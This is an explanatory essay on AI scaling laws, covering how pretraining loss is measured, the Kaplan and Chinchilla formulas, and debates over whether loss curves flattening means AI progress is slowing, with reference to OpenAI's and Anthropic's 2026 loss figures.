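# Scaling curves and the pace of AI progress: can one flatten while the other continues?

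## What does it mean to say that AI progress follows a power law?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make one by adjusting billions of numerical settings, called parameters, until the program predicts well what comes next in a huge collection of writing and code. The more computation and data they put into training, the smaller the prediction error becomes, and it shrinks along a smooth curve that they can plot in advance. These companies have long relied on this pattern. Researchers at the Chinese firm Baidu showed in 2017 that it holds for images, speech and language, and OpenAI coined the name "scaling laws" in 2020, as Booth recounts in *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (2024). The curve is what mathematicians call a power law, which is why people loosely say that AI progress follows one.

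In late 2024, employees of all three companies anonymously told reporters that their next models had gained less from extra size than they had hoped. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a newsletter article from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI, reviewed these reports and ended with the opinion that "AI's power-law curves may be flattening, but we don't see overall progress slowing." Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in the field, made a similar argument when he spoke to Booth. He said that every tenfold increase in scale requires new inventions, so scaling alone might not be enough, but that this doesn't mean AI as a whole will slow down. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's methods, disagreed, telling Booth that the systems were no longer following the supposed mathematical laws and that "it seems like we are stuck".

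To conclude from failing scaling laws that progress has stalled, Marcus must also assume that scale was the only thing driving progress. Without that assumption, the newsletter's sentence is coherent, because its two halves describe different curves. The scaling curve plots a model's prediction error against resources, with the training method held fixed. The curve of overall progress plots the abilities of the best available systems over time, and developers may change anything between one point and the next.

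### Loss and compute

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Trillions of these corrections produce a base model.

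To grade a base model, they run it on text it has not seen. If the text has *N* tokens to predict, the pretraining loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid \text{the tokens before } x_i)$$

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how loss is calculated. Suppose each word is one token and a model assigns made-up probabilities of 0.05 to "really", 0.25 to "like" and 0.02 to "chocolate", each based on the words before it. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.996, 1.386 and 3.912, and their average, 2.765, is the loss. The loss is also called log-perplexity, because raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity. Here the perplexity is about 16, which means the model's average uncertainty is the same as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words. A better model that assigned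 "chocolate" a probability of 0.04 would have a loss of 2.534.

No model could bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. After "I really like", for example, the next word could be "jazz" or many other words. The part of the loss that comes from this unpredictability is called the irreducible loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the company does not know how large the irreducible loss is for its own test data.

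A loss figure also depends on the text used to test the model. Code is more repetitive than conversation, so the same model will usually have a lower loss on code. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figure changes with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Two companies that use different tokenizers and test sets can't directly compare their figures.

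The resource on the other axis is usually training compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The Batch's *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains, Real-Time Video Generation, China AI Chips Blocked*, the newsletter issue in which the DeepLearning.AI article appeared, includes an experiment with both quantities. Xiuying Wei and colleagues in Lausanne trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters with 2.10 × 10²⁰ FLOP and reached a perplexity of 12.46, a loss of 2.52. They then replaced some of its internal components with approximations that needed less compute. The second version took 1.66 × 10²⁰ FLOP and reached a perplexity of 12.86, a loss of 2.55. Commercial models are far larger. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, put most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026 below 10²⁶ FLOP each, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*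 (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. That ceiling is nearly half a million times the compute of the larger Lausanne run.

The two Lausanne results do not make a scaling curve, since the method changed between them. To produce one, the team would have to train a single design at several compute budgets and plot the loss at each. They would need a second curve for the other design to tell which one reaches a lower loss with the same compute.

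### The power law

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. In symbols, *y* = *kx*⁻ᵇ, where *k* and *b* are constants. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss (the loss above the irreducible part) by 0.9. If a model trained with 10²² FLOP has a reducible loss of 1.00, then 10²³ FLOP gives 0.90, 10²⁴ gives 0.81 and 10²⁵ gives 0.73. The last step takes a hundred times as much additional compute as the first but reduces the loss by slightly less.

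On ordinary axes, these numbers fall steeply and then seem to go flat. On logarithmic axes, where each equal distance stands for multiplication by the same factor, they lie on a straight line. The word "flattening" is therefore ambiguous. Any power law of this kind flattens on ordinary axes from the start. A scaling law fails only when the points leave the straight line, which is a much stronger claim and needs its own test.

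A power law in compute also doesn't imply that progress slows over time. If a company in the example multiplies its compute by ten every two years, its reducible loss falls by 10 percent every two years, for as long as it can pay. The percentage improvement per year stays constant while the bill rises steeply. The pace of progress therefore depends on how fast spending grows, even if methods don't improve.

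People often miss this because a chart of loss against time looks like a scaling curve. One example is OpenAI's much-discussed loss chart of November 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes it as plotting the loss of successive base models on a fixed set of the company's code against their release dates. Scale, methods and training data all changed between models, and their effects can't be separated using the chart. Raschka said he would still love to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

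### Measuring overall progress

After pretraining, developers train a model further with reinforcement learning (RL) before releasing it to the public. In RL, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes the successful ones more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says that models learn to solve science problems and write code through RL, and notes that pretraining loss does not depend on RL.

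Developers can also use more computation when someone runs the finished model, which is called inference compute. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, did better than earlier models on reasoning problems because it wrote out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI acknowledges that such chains of thought raise capability drastically but do nothing for perplexity. Perplexity doesn't improve because the test requires the base model to predict each token of an existing text immediately, without writing out intermediate steps first.

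So measuring overall progress requires a score for finished systems. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into a single number per model. Epoch assumes that

$$\text{score of model } m \text{ on benchmark } b = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and *σ* is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A computer then finds the values that best fit the whole table of results. With *α* set to 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, a model one unit below scores 27 percent, and a model two units above scores 88 percent.

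Epoch AI rescales and shifts these raw units for convenience. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version of the index and scores about 150 on the current one. Like a temperature scale, the index has a zero and a unit size that somebody chose. When a model gains a point, the number of extra questions it answers correctly depends on the benchmark, and is almost zero if the benchmark is much too easy or much too hard. The estimates are also rough. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 Pro at 150.48, with a range from 147.41 to 157.34, so a gap of a point or two means little.

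A deeper problem is that the spacing between models comes from the choice of the logistic function. A different S-shaped curve could fit the same results about as well and keep nearly the same ranking, but space the models differently. The index is therefore good evidence that one model beats another, but weaker evidence that one year's advance was bigger than the next year's.

The other common measure is the 50% time horizon of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has a model try the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours, however quickly the model works.

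A model's time horizon is measured in minutes of human work, so it can depend heavily on which humans are timed. On tasks from maintaining its own software, METR found its staff about ten times faster than the outsiders it had hired as a reference. It also isn't obvious that ability grows in proportion to minutes. If one model has a horizon of five hours and its successor has one of twelve, the successor has gained seven hours, which is more than the five gained by all earlier models together, but it has gained about one and a quarter doublings. Counting in doublings seems much closer to how much a new version of a product usually improves, though the data don't rule out counting in minutes.

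In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that benchmarks need tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong, which favours tidy problems over messy real work. He also argues, using data from inside OpenAI and Google, that extrapolated horizons overstate what AI does at those companies, by a growing margin. If he is right, both the level of the horizon and its growth rate are poor guides to practical usefulness.

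### How loss and scores come apart

The following table describes two imaginary companies over two years. All the numbers are invented, and the index is a scale like the ECI.

| Company | Year | Loss of base model | Index score | 50% time horizon |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| North | 0 | 0.90 | 130 | 10 minutes |
| North | 1 | 0.90 | 138 | 40 minutes |
| North | 2 | 0.90 | 146 | 160 minutes |
| South | 0 | 0.90 | 130 | 10 minutes |
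| South | 1 | 0.86 | 131 | 11 minutes |
| South | 2 | 0.82 | 132 | 12 minutes |

North keeps one base model throughout. In the first year it adds a large amount of RL, and in the second it lets the model reason for longer and run its own code. The loss cannot change because the base model is the same, but the horizon grows sixteenfold. North's constant losses are not evidence of a flattening scaling curve, because North never tried a larger model.

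South trains a bigger base model every year and does little with it afterwards. The loss falls steadily, so the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 41 to 44 percent. But loss is an average over every token in the test text, and much of South's gain may come from predicting names, layout and turns of phrase that no benchmark tests. A long task may also need twenty correct steps in a row, and a model that now fails at the ninth step instead of the sixth still scores zero.

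Real models have behaved in both ways. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index. In the same figures, GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores only 137.

Loss still matters to overall progress. OpenAI's Pachocki holds that pretraining creates the intelligence, and that prompting or RL then draws out the base model's latent abilities. If so, a lasting halt in pretraining would eventually halt everything else, because North would run out of latent abilities to draw out. If RL can instead build abilities that the base model lacked, North could continue for much longer. Much of the disagreement about flattening is about which view of RL is right, and no definition can settle that.

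The DeepLearning.AI article listed several developments alongside its claim that progress was not slowing: smaller and more efficient models, synthetic training data, and agentic workflows, in which software calls a model repeatedly to complete a task. These are part of a wider set of channels, or distinct sources of improvement. Scaling up pretraining moves a model along its scaling curve. Better methods put the next model on a curve with lower loss for the same compute, and better data can do the same. The remaining channels are RL, inference compute, and tools such as web search or code execution, all of which can make a finished system more capable without changing its base model's loss.

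## When is a scaling curve really flattening?

To tell whether a curve has flattened, researchers need a prediction of where the next point should fall. They get one by training many small models, recording the loss of each and fitting a formula to the results. The usual reference points are two formulas from 2020 and 2022. Only the 2022 formula includes an irreducible loss, a minimum that scaling cannot reduce, so it predicts that the curve will level off as it approaches that minimum.

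### The law of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models at OpenAI with up to 1.5 billion parameters. When they had enough text and chose the best model size for each compute budget, the loss followed

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where *C* is the compute. The constant *C*꜀ depends on the tokenizer and has no deeper meaning, so the exponent is the interesting part. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, which is about a million. The fit held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of a bend at the upper end.

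With unlimited compute, this formula gives a loss of zero, which is impossible because text is partly unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues pointed this out and tried to estimate where the formula would break, using a separate formula for the lowest loss that a given amount of text allows. They estimated that efficient training needed only slowly growing amounts of text, so at some scale the compute formula would give a loss below that limit. The two formulas gave the same loss, about 1.7, at about 10²⁴ FLOP. They conjectured that this might be roughly the irreducible loss, but warned that the numbers were highly uncertain. The calculation also relied on their advice about how large a model to train with a given amount of compute, which later work overturned.

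### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with an explicit floor:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Their published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. (*E* is probably close to the earlier guess of 1.7 by luck, since the two teams used different text and different tokenizers.) The formula is usually named after Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model they trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their conclusions.

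The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for a model of that size. Suppose a developer raises compute tenfold, and then tenfold again. Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, and Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion, so each grows by √10, or about 3.16, at every step.

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Reducible loss | Total loss |
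|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ×1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| ×10 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.175 | 1.865 |
| ×100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.124 | 1.814 |

Both steps cut the reducible loss by 29 percent, and the law holds exactly because every number is calculated from the formula. The loss itself falls by 0.072 in the first step and by only 0.051 in the second, although the second takes ten times as much additional compute. Someone who saw only the last column would probably say that the curve is flattening.

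This is why steadily growing spending brings the same percentage improvement every year. If the reducible loss is *R* = *kC*⁻ᵇ and compute grows by a factor *g* each year from a starting value *C*₀, then after *t* years

$$R(t) = k\,(C_0\,g^{t})^{-b} = R(0)\,\left(g^{-b}\right)^{t}$$

If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the reducible loss is multiplied by a constant factor, *g*⁻ᵇ, each year. The two reducible terms in the Chinchilla formula have slightly different exponents, so this factor drifts a little, but *b* = 0.15 is a good approximation in this range. With that value, the reducible loss falls by about 19 percent a year if compute quadruples every year, and by about 10 percent if it doubles.

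The remaining reducible loss depends on *E*, and the published value of *E* seems to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, redid the fit at Epoch AI. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. Their fit gives *E* = 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, and exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for tokens. One of the original team's lead authors explained that the team's fitting software had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 added a further error, inflating the third term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset.

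Besiroglu and colleagues also objected that Hoffmann and colleagues had reported an implausibly narrow range for the exponent that sets the best model size, one that would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes an independent check that re-extracted the data from the chart and got a range more than forty times as wide as the published one. The check did not change the main advice to scale parameters and tokens together.

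With the new constants, the losses in the worked example become 1.97, 1.92 and 1.89. The old constants gave the hundredfold model a loss of 1.814, slightly below the new floor of 1.817, so under the new constants no model of any size could reach it. The two fits disagree even though both teams used the same formula and largely the same experiments.

### Five things people call flattening

A curve that seems to flatten is often just following the ordinary shape of a power law, as in the table above. To check this, a developer needs models of several sizes trained with the same method. It fits the formula to the smaller models and compares the largest model's loss with the prediction. If they match, the scaling law still holds, even if the gain looks disappointing.

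A curve of loss against time can also flatten because developers have stopped increasing their inputs so quickly. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from October 2025, describes such a case. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, and another such step would have put GPT-5 at about 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. He considered a hundredfold increase every two years unrealistic because it requires ten times the capacity every year. Identifying this kind of flattening requires knowing each model's training compute. If the loss levels off when plotted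 against dates but stays on its line when plotted against compute, the scaling law still holds and compute has been growing more slowly. Raschka was in effect asking for this test when he wished to see OpenAI's loss chart with FLOP on the horizontal axis.

The curve may instead be approaching the irreducible loss, or floor. On logarithmic axes, the total loss then bends towards the horizontal while the reducible loss stays on a straight line. To plot the reducible loss, an analyst must subtract an estimate of the floor, because nobody knows its exact value. In the worked example, the correct floor of 1.69 gives two equal falls of 29 percent in reducible loss. If the analyst guesses 1.50, the falls are 16 and then 14 percent, and a curve that follows its law perfectly seems to flatten. A guess of 1.80 gives falls of 53 and then 79 percent, and the same curve seems to accelerate. Any claim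 about this kind of flattening therefore needs an estimate of the floor with its margin of error, from runs over a wide range of compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares several optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters) and fits all their loss curves with one shared floor. That seems sensible, because the floor comes from unpredictability in the text, which shouldn't depend on the optimizer, and every extra curve then helps to locate the floor.

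A more serious possibility is that the exponent itself changes, so that each tenfold increase in compute removes a smaller share of the reducible loss than before. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for this. With a single break, it is

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{x}{d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}$$

where *y* is the loss or error, *x* is the compute (or another input) and *a* is the floor. Far below the break at *d*₁, the bracket is close to 1, and what remains is an ordinary power law with exponent *c*₀. Far above the break, the bracket is close to (*x*/*d*₁)^(1/*f*₁), so the whole factor becomes (*x*/*d*₁)^(−*c*₁) and the exponent becomes *c*₀ + *c*₁. The constant *f*₁ sets how gradual the change is. Suppose *c*₀ is 0.15 and *c*₁ is −0.10. Then a tenfold increase in compute removes 29 percent of the reducible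 loss before the break, but only 11 percent after it. For several breaks, the formula has one such bracket for each.

Caballero and colleagues fitted this and four older formulas to small-scale results and tested them on larger runs that they had held back. Theirs gave the best prediction on 69 percent of the image-classification tasks and 75 percent of the language tasks, while no other formula was best on more than 14 and 10 percent, respectively. They concede that, with enough breaks, the formula can fit any smooth curve, which is why its predictions on the held-back runs matter more than how well it fits the small-scale results. However, if a break is sharp and lies beyond the largest run so far, the bracket equals 1 for all the existing data, so the data contain no trace of the break. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues that a single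 best-fitting curve hides how uncertain such extrapolations are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local descriptions, since different ranges can have different slopes.

To identify a changed exponent, a developer needs runs on both sides of the suspected break, all using the same method, and the change must appear under every plausible estimate of the floor. This is hard in practice because, over a short range, a floor and a break can both bend the curve. Hoffmann and colleagues found such a bend when they fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their results and got different slopes. The two explanations can be distinguished only with much more compute, because the slope of the total loss keeps shrinking near a floor but settles at a new value after a break.

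Finally, people say that scaling has flattened when scores on a benchmark are near the maximum. In Epoch AI's logistic model of test scores, an AI system whose capability is one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73 percent. Further steps of one unit bring it to 88, 95 and 98 percent. The gains shrink from 15 points to 3 because the score cannot exceed 100 percent. If the same systems' scores are still climbing quickly on a harder test, only the first benchmark is saturated. Most benchmarks eventually saturate. Pachocki of OpenAI notes that the tests in use at the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by GPT-4.

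The anonymous reports of late 2024 are hard to interpret for this reason. A report that a new model gained less from its extra size than the company had hoped would rule out slower growth of inputs, but it fits all the other explanations, including that the company had hoped for more than the formula predicted.

### The scaling paradox

Even if the scaling law holds perfectly, the returns on compute may be poor. *The Scaling Paradox*, by the philosopher Toby Ord and published by Forethought, makes this argument. The well-known 2020 charts show loss falling in a straight line, but the line's steepness is meaningless because both axes are logarithmic and the plotting software stretched them so that the line runs from corner to corner. The numbers on the axes show that compute had to grow a millionfold for the loss to fall from 6 to 3. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute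 required grows as the twentieth power of the accuracy. Ord adds that better methods reduce the compute required by some factor without changing the exponent. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that developers had achieved one such halving of the loss, and that scaling would probably end after another.

This inefficient process has still produced impressive systems. Ord's explanation is that in 2020, companies still had room to multiply their spending many thousands of times, and the possible rewards were large enough to justify it.

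Ord's arithmetic is right, but he counts the irreducible loss as error that more compute should remove. Under the Chinchilla law, a loss of 1.94 can never halve, because more than half of it is irreducible. Halving only the reducible part takes about 100 times the compute with the original constants, and about 50 times with those of Besiroglu and colleagues. That much compute is still expensive, so Ord's point about costs holds, but the increase is far smaller than "a million times".

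Kaplan and colleagues gave a reason to prefer reducible loss as a measure. If you added a string of random tokens to every passage in the training and test text, the average loss would rise by a constant, because nobody can predict random tokens, but the model would predict the real text just as well as before. Only the loss above the floor would indicate the model's quality, and a small reduction in it could reflect a big improvement. Pachocki goes further and predicts that as OpenAI nears the floor, perplexity will appear to improve more slowly while each small gain brings a larger increase in intelligence.

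Hoffmann and colleagues' comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher offers some support. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, had used the same compute but only 300 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula puts Chinchilla's loss just 0.03 to 0.06 lower than Gopher's, depending on which constants one uses. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher answered 60.0 percent correctly and Chinchilla 67.6 percent, or about a fifth fewer errors. On BIG-bench, another collection of tasks, the average rose from 54.4 to 65.1 percent. A difference in loss that would be barely visible on most charts therefore went with a clear difference in test results, though the comparison isn't perfectly clean because the two models also differed in their optimizer and slightly in their tokenizer.

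AI may keep improving at long tasks while a scaling curve flattens, because small gains in accuracy at each step compound. If a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, it completes a 20-step task 12 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it succeeds 36 percent of the time, about three times as often.

This reply to Ord works mostly in hindsight. Pachocki acknowledges that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, said more bluntly that nobody on Earth had predicted this. Someone who expects the next 0.05 reduction in loss to bring a great leap can't say what the leap will consist of, but can always find one afterwards.

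### From loss to task scores

In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained models of several sizes using different ways of stretching a limited supply of text. When they plotted task performance against loss on unseen text, all the models fell on a single curve, whatever their size or training data. This is strong evidence that loss predicts performance, at least for average scores and small models. But small models score close to chance on tests of mathematics and programming, so for those tests the researchers measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer. That measure is itself a kind of loss, so it is less surprising that loss on unseen text predicts it. For five easier benchmarks, they used ordinary accuracy, averaged over all five.

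According to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which covers models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on a single task varies considerably between copies of a model saved at different points in training, particularly when the model is small. The average over eight tasks is steadier. So a score that fails to improve on one benchmark is weak evidence of flattening, even if the model's loss has fallen as expected.

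Loss is a less reliable guide when the training method changes. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a wide model with 64 layers and a narrow one with 256. The wide model had a significantly lower training loss but did slightly worse on tasks. In the experiments for *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), researchers varied weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, and then trained the finished base models further on reasoning problems. Lower pretraining loss usually went with better results, but in three of the five groups of models, some with lower loss ended up worse. The setting that gave the lowest pretraining loss did not always give the best final model.

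Loss is therefore most informative in a true scaling experiment, where the method stays the same, and less so across a company's successive products.

Even in a clean experiment, the average can hide large differences between subjects. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher but did worse on four MMLU subjects: college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and moral scenarios. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) looks for such differences in the loss itself by fitting a power law to the ratio between a model's losses on two kinds of text. The sign of the exponent indicates whether the gap between them narrows or widens with scale. A developer that tracks only the average could see a straight scaling curve when its models have almost stopped improving at mathematics, or a flattening curve when they are improving at mathematics faster than before.

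## What happened to pretraining loss between 2022 and 2026?

OpenAI's pretraining loss fell sharply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, hardly changed for most of the next three years, and fell sharply again in 2026. Outsiders learned this only in November 2026, when the company published its figures. Until then, they debated whether the loss had flattened using leaks, the absence of expected products, and the reception of one expensive model.

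### Orion and GPT-4.5

The best-known leak of November 2024 concerned Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, a newsletter article from that December, summarizes the press reports. The Information, a technology news site, wrote that Orion beat OpenAI's earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. Bloomberg wrote that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of the company's expectations and that Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in Anthropic's new family, was behind schedule. Anthropic had promised Opus for 2024, but the promise then disappeared from its website.

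Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left in 2024 to start a rival company, told Reuters that November that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At the NeurIPS conference in December, he said that pretraining as we know it would end, because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet to supply the text. A shortage of text is compatible with a scaling law that holds exactly. Under the Chinchilla formula, limiting training to 1.4 trillion tokens adds 0.163 to the loss compared with unlimited text, however large the model is.

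SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, disputed the story about Anthropic. It reported that Claude 3.5 Opus had finished training, performed well and scaled as it should, and that Anthropic had kept it in-house to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and help score that model's answers. This is believable given Anthropic's prices, which Understanding AI lists as $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A company that could move most of a large model's ability into a smaller one had little reason to sell the large one at that price difference. Both stories explain why customers never got Claude 3.5 Opus, so its absence is weak evidence about any scaling curve.

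In February 2025, OpenAI released Orion, the product of its biggest pretraining run, as GPT-4.5, and many observers found it disappointing. Coding was the work many customers cared about most, and Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI itself judged GPT-4.5 worse at it than a smaller Anthropic model. That model, nicknamed Claude 3.6 Sonnet, was an update released four months earlier.

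### OpenAI's figures

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki published the losses on OpenAI's own code for its base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and for an unreleased internal model. His essay gives rounded losses for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the model that began solving open problems in mathematics. The other losses below, and the scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index, come from IT之家's account of Anthropic's reply. The fourth column converts each loss *L* into *e*⁻ᴸ, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token.

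| Model | Released | Loss | Typical probability | AECI |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37.2% | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40.3% | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | – | about 0.76 | 46.8% | – |

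Two days later, Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two connected straight lines to these losses, leaving out the unreleased model. The fitted loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in less than five months at the new rate, but would need almost three years at the old one.

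But the multiple of seven is relative to the old rate of 0.022 a year, which averages one large drop and a long flat stretch. At that rate, the loss would fall by roughly 0.08 from 2022 to early 2026, and it fell by about that much from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. From GPT-4 to o3, released two years later, it fell by only about 0.01. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little difference even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

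Release dates also distort the slope, because companies can launch models months after training them. If we date GPT-3.5 to the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, GPT-4 followed three and a half months later, and the loss between them fell at a yearly rate of nearly 0.28, faster than in 2026. That rate is misleading because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it.

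GPT-4.5 had already reached a loss of 0.876 in February 2025. If we start from there, the loss fell by about 0.066 a year to reach 0.76 by November 2026, three times METR's earlier rate. The loss clearly fell faster in 2026 than in the three years before, but seven times faster is only one of several defensible estimates.

### The same loss, different scores

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve, published beside OpenAI's. The loss falls over time in both. Kaplan warns that readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released. The November model has a much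 lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

Kaplan's main point against relying on loss is that scores can rise while loss stays the same, as they did from GPT-4o to o1 and o3. Their losses are so close that OpenAI probably built all three on the same base model or close relatives, and gained the 22 points on AECI through later reasoning training. Over the same period, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost equal losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

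If several products share a base model, the flat part of OpenAI's chart is also weaker evidence than it seems. The three points at a loss of 0.90 may be a single attempt to lower the loss that OpenAI measured three times, rather than three separate attempts that failed.

Kaplan's figures also give no sign that scaling up pretraining had stopped working by GPT-4.5. Its loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its score is 10 points higher, though OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, so pretraining need not deserve all the credit. GPT-4.5 scores below o1 and o3, and in early 2025 many people concluded from results like these that larger pretraining runs no longer helped. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison, because neither it nor GPT-4.5 had o1's reasoning training. That training had already gained o1 15.5 points over GPT-4o with practically no change in loss. Large pretraining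 runs had become a worse investment than reasoning training, which can happen even while a scaling law holds perfectly.

GPT-4.5's score of 137 is also higher than the 133 of Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which You thinks OpenAI found better at coding. A model can score higher on a general index and still be worse at coding, because the index averages over many subjects. So the disappointment of early 2025 partly reflected what customers wanted to use the models for.

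The same comparison weakens Pachocki's account of OpenAI's progress in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving open problems to its models for more than a year, and he says that groundbreaking results began once it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Mowshowitz believes the account but doubts that it establishes a cause, because almost everything about these models improves over time. Models with a loss close to 0.90 differ by 22 points on AECI, so much of the 0.76 model's mathematical skill could also come from what OpenAI did after pretraining. OpenAI could separate the effect of pretraining from that of later training by giving an older base model the same later training and the same problems. This test would be expensive.

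Loss is still useful to developers. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as the basis of a limit on development.

### Why the loss stopped falling

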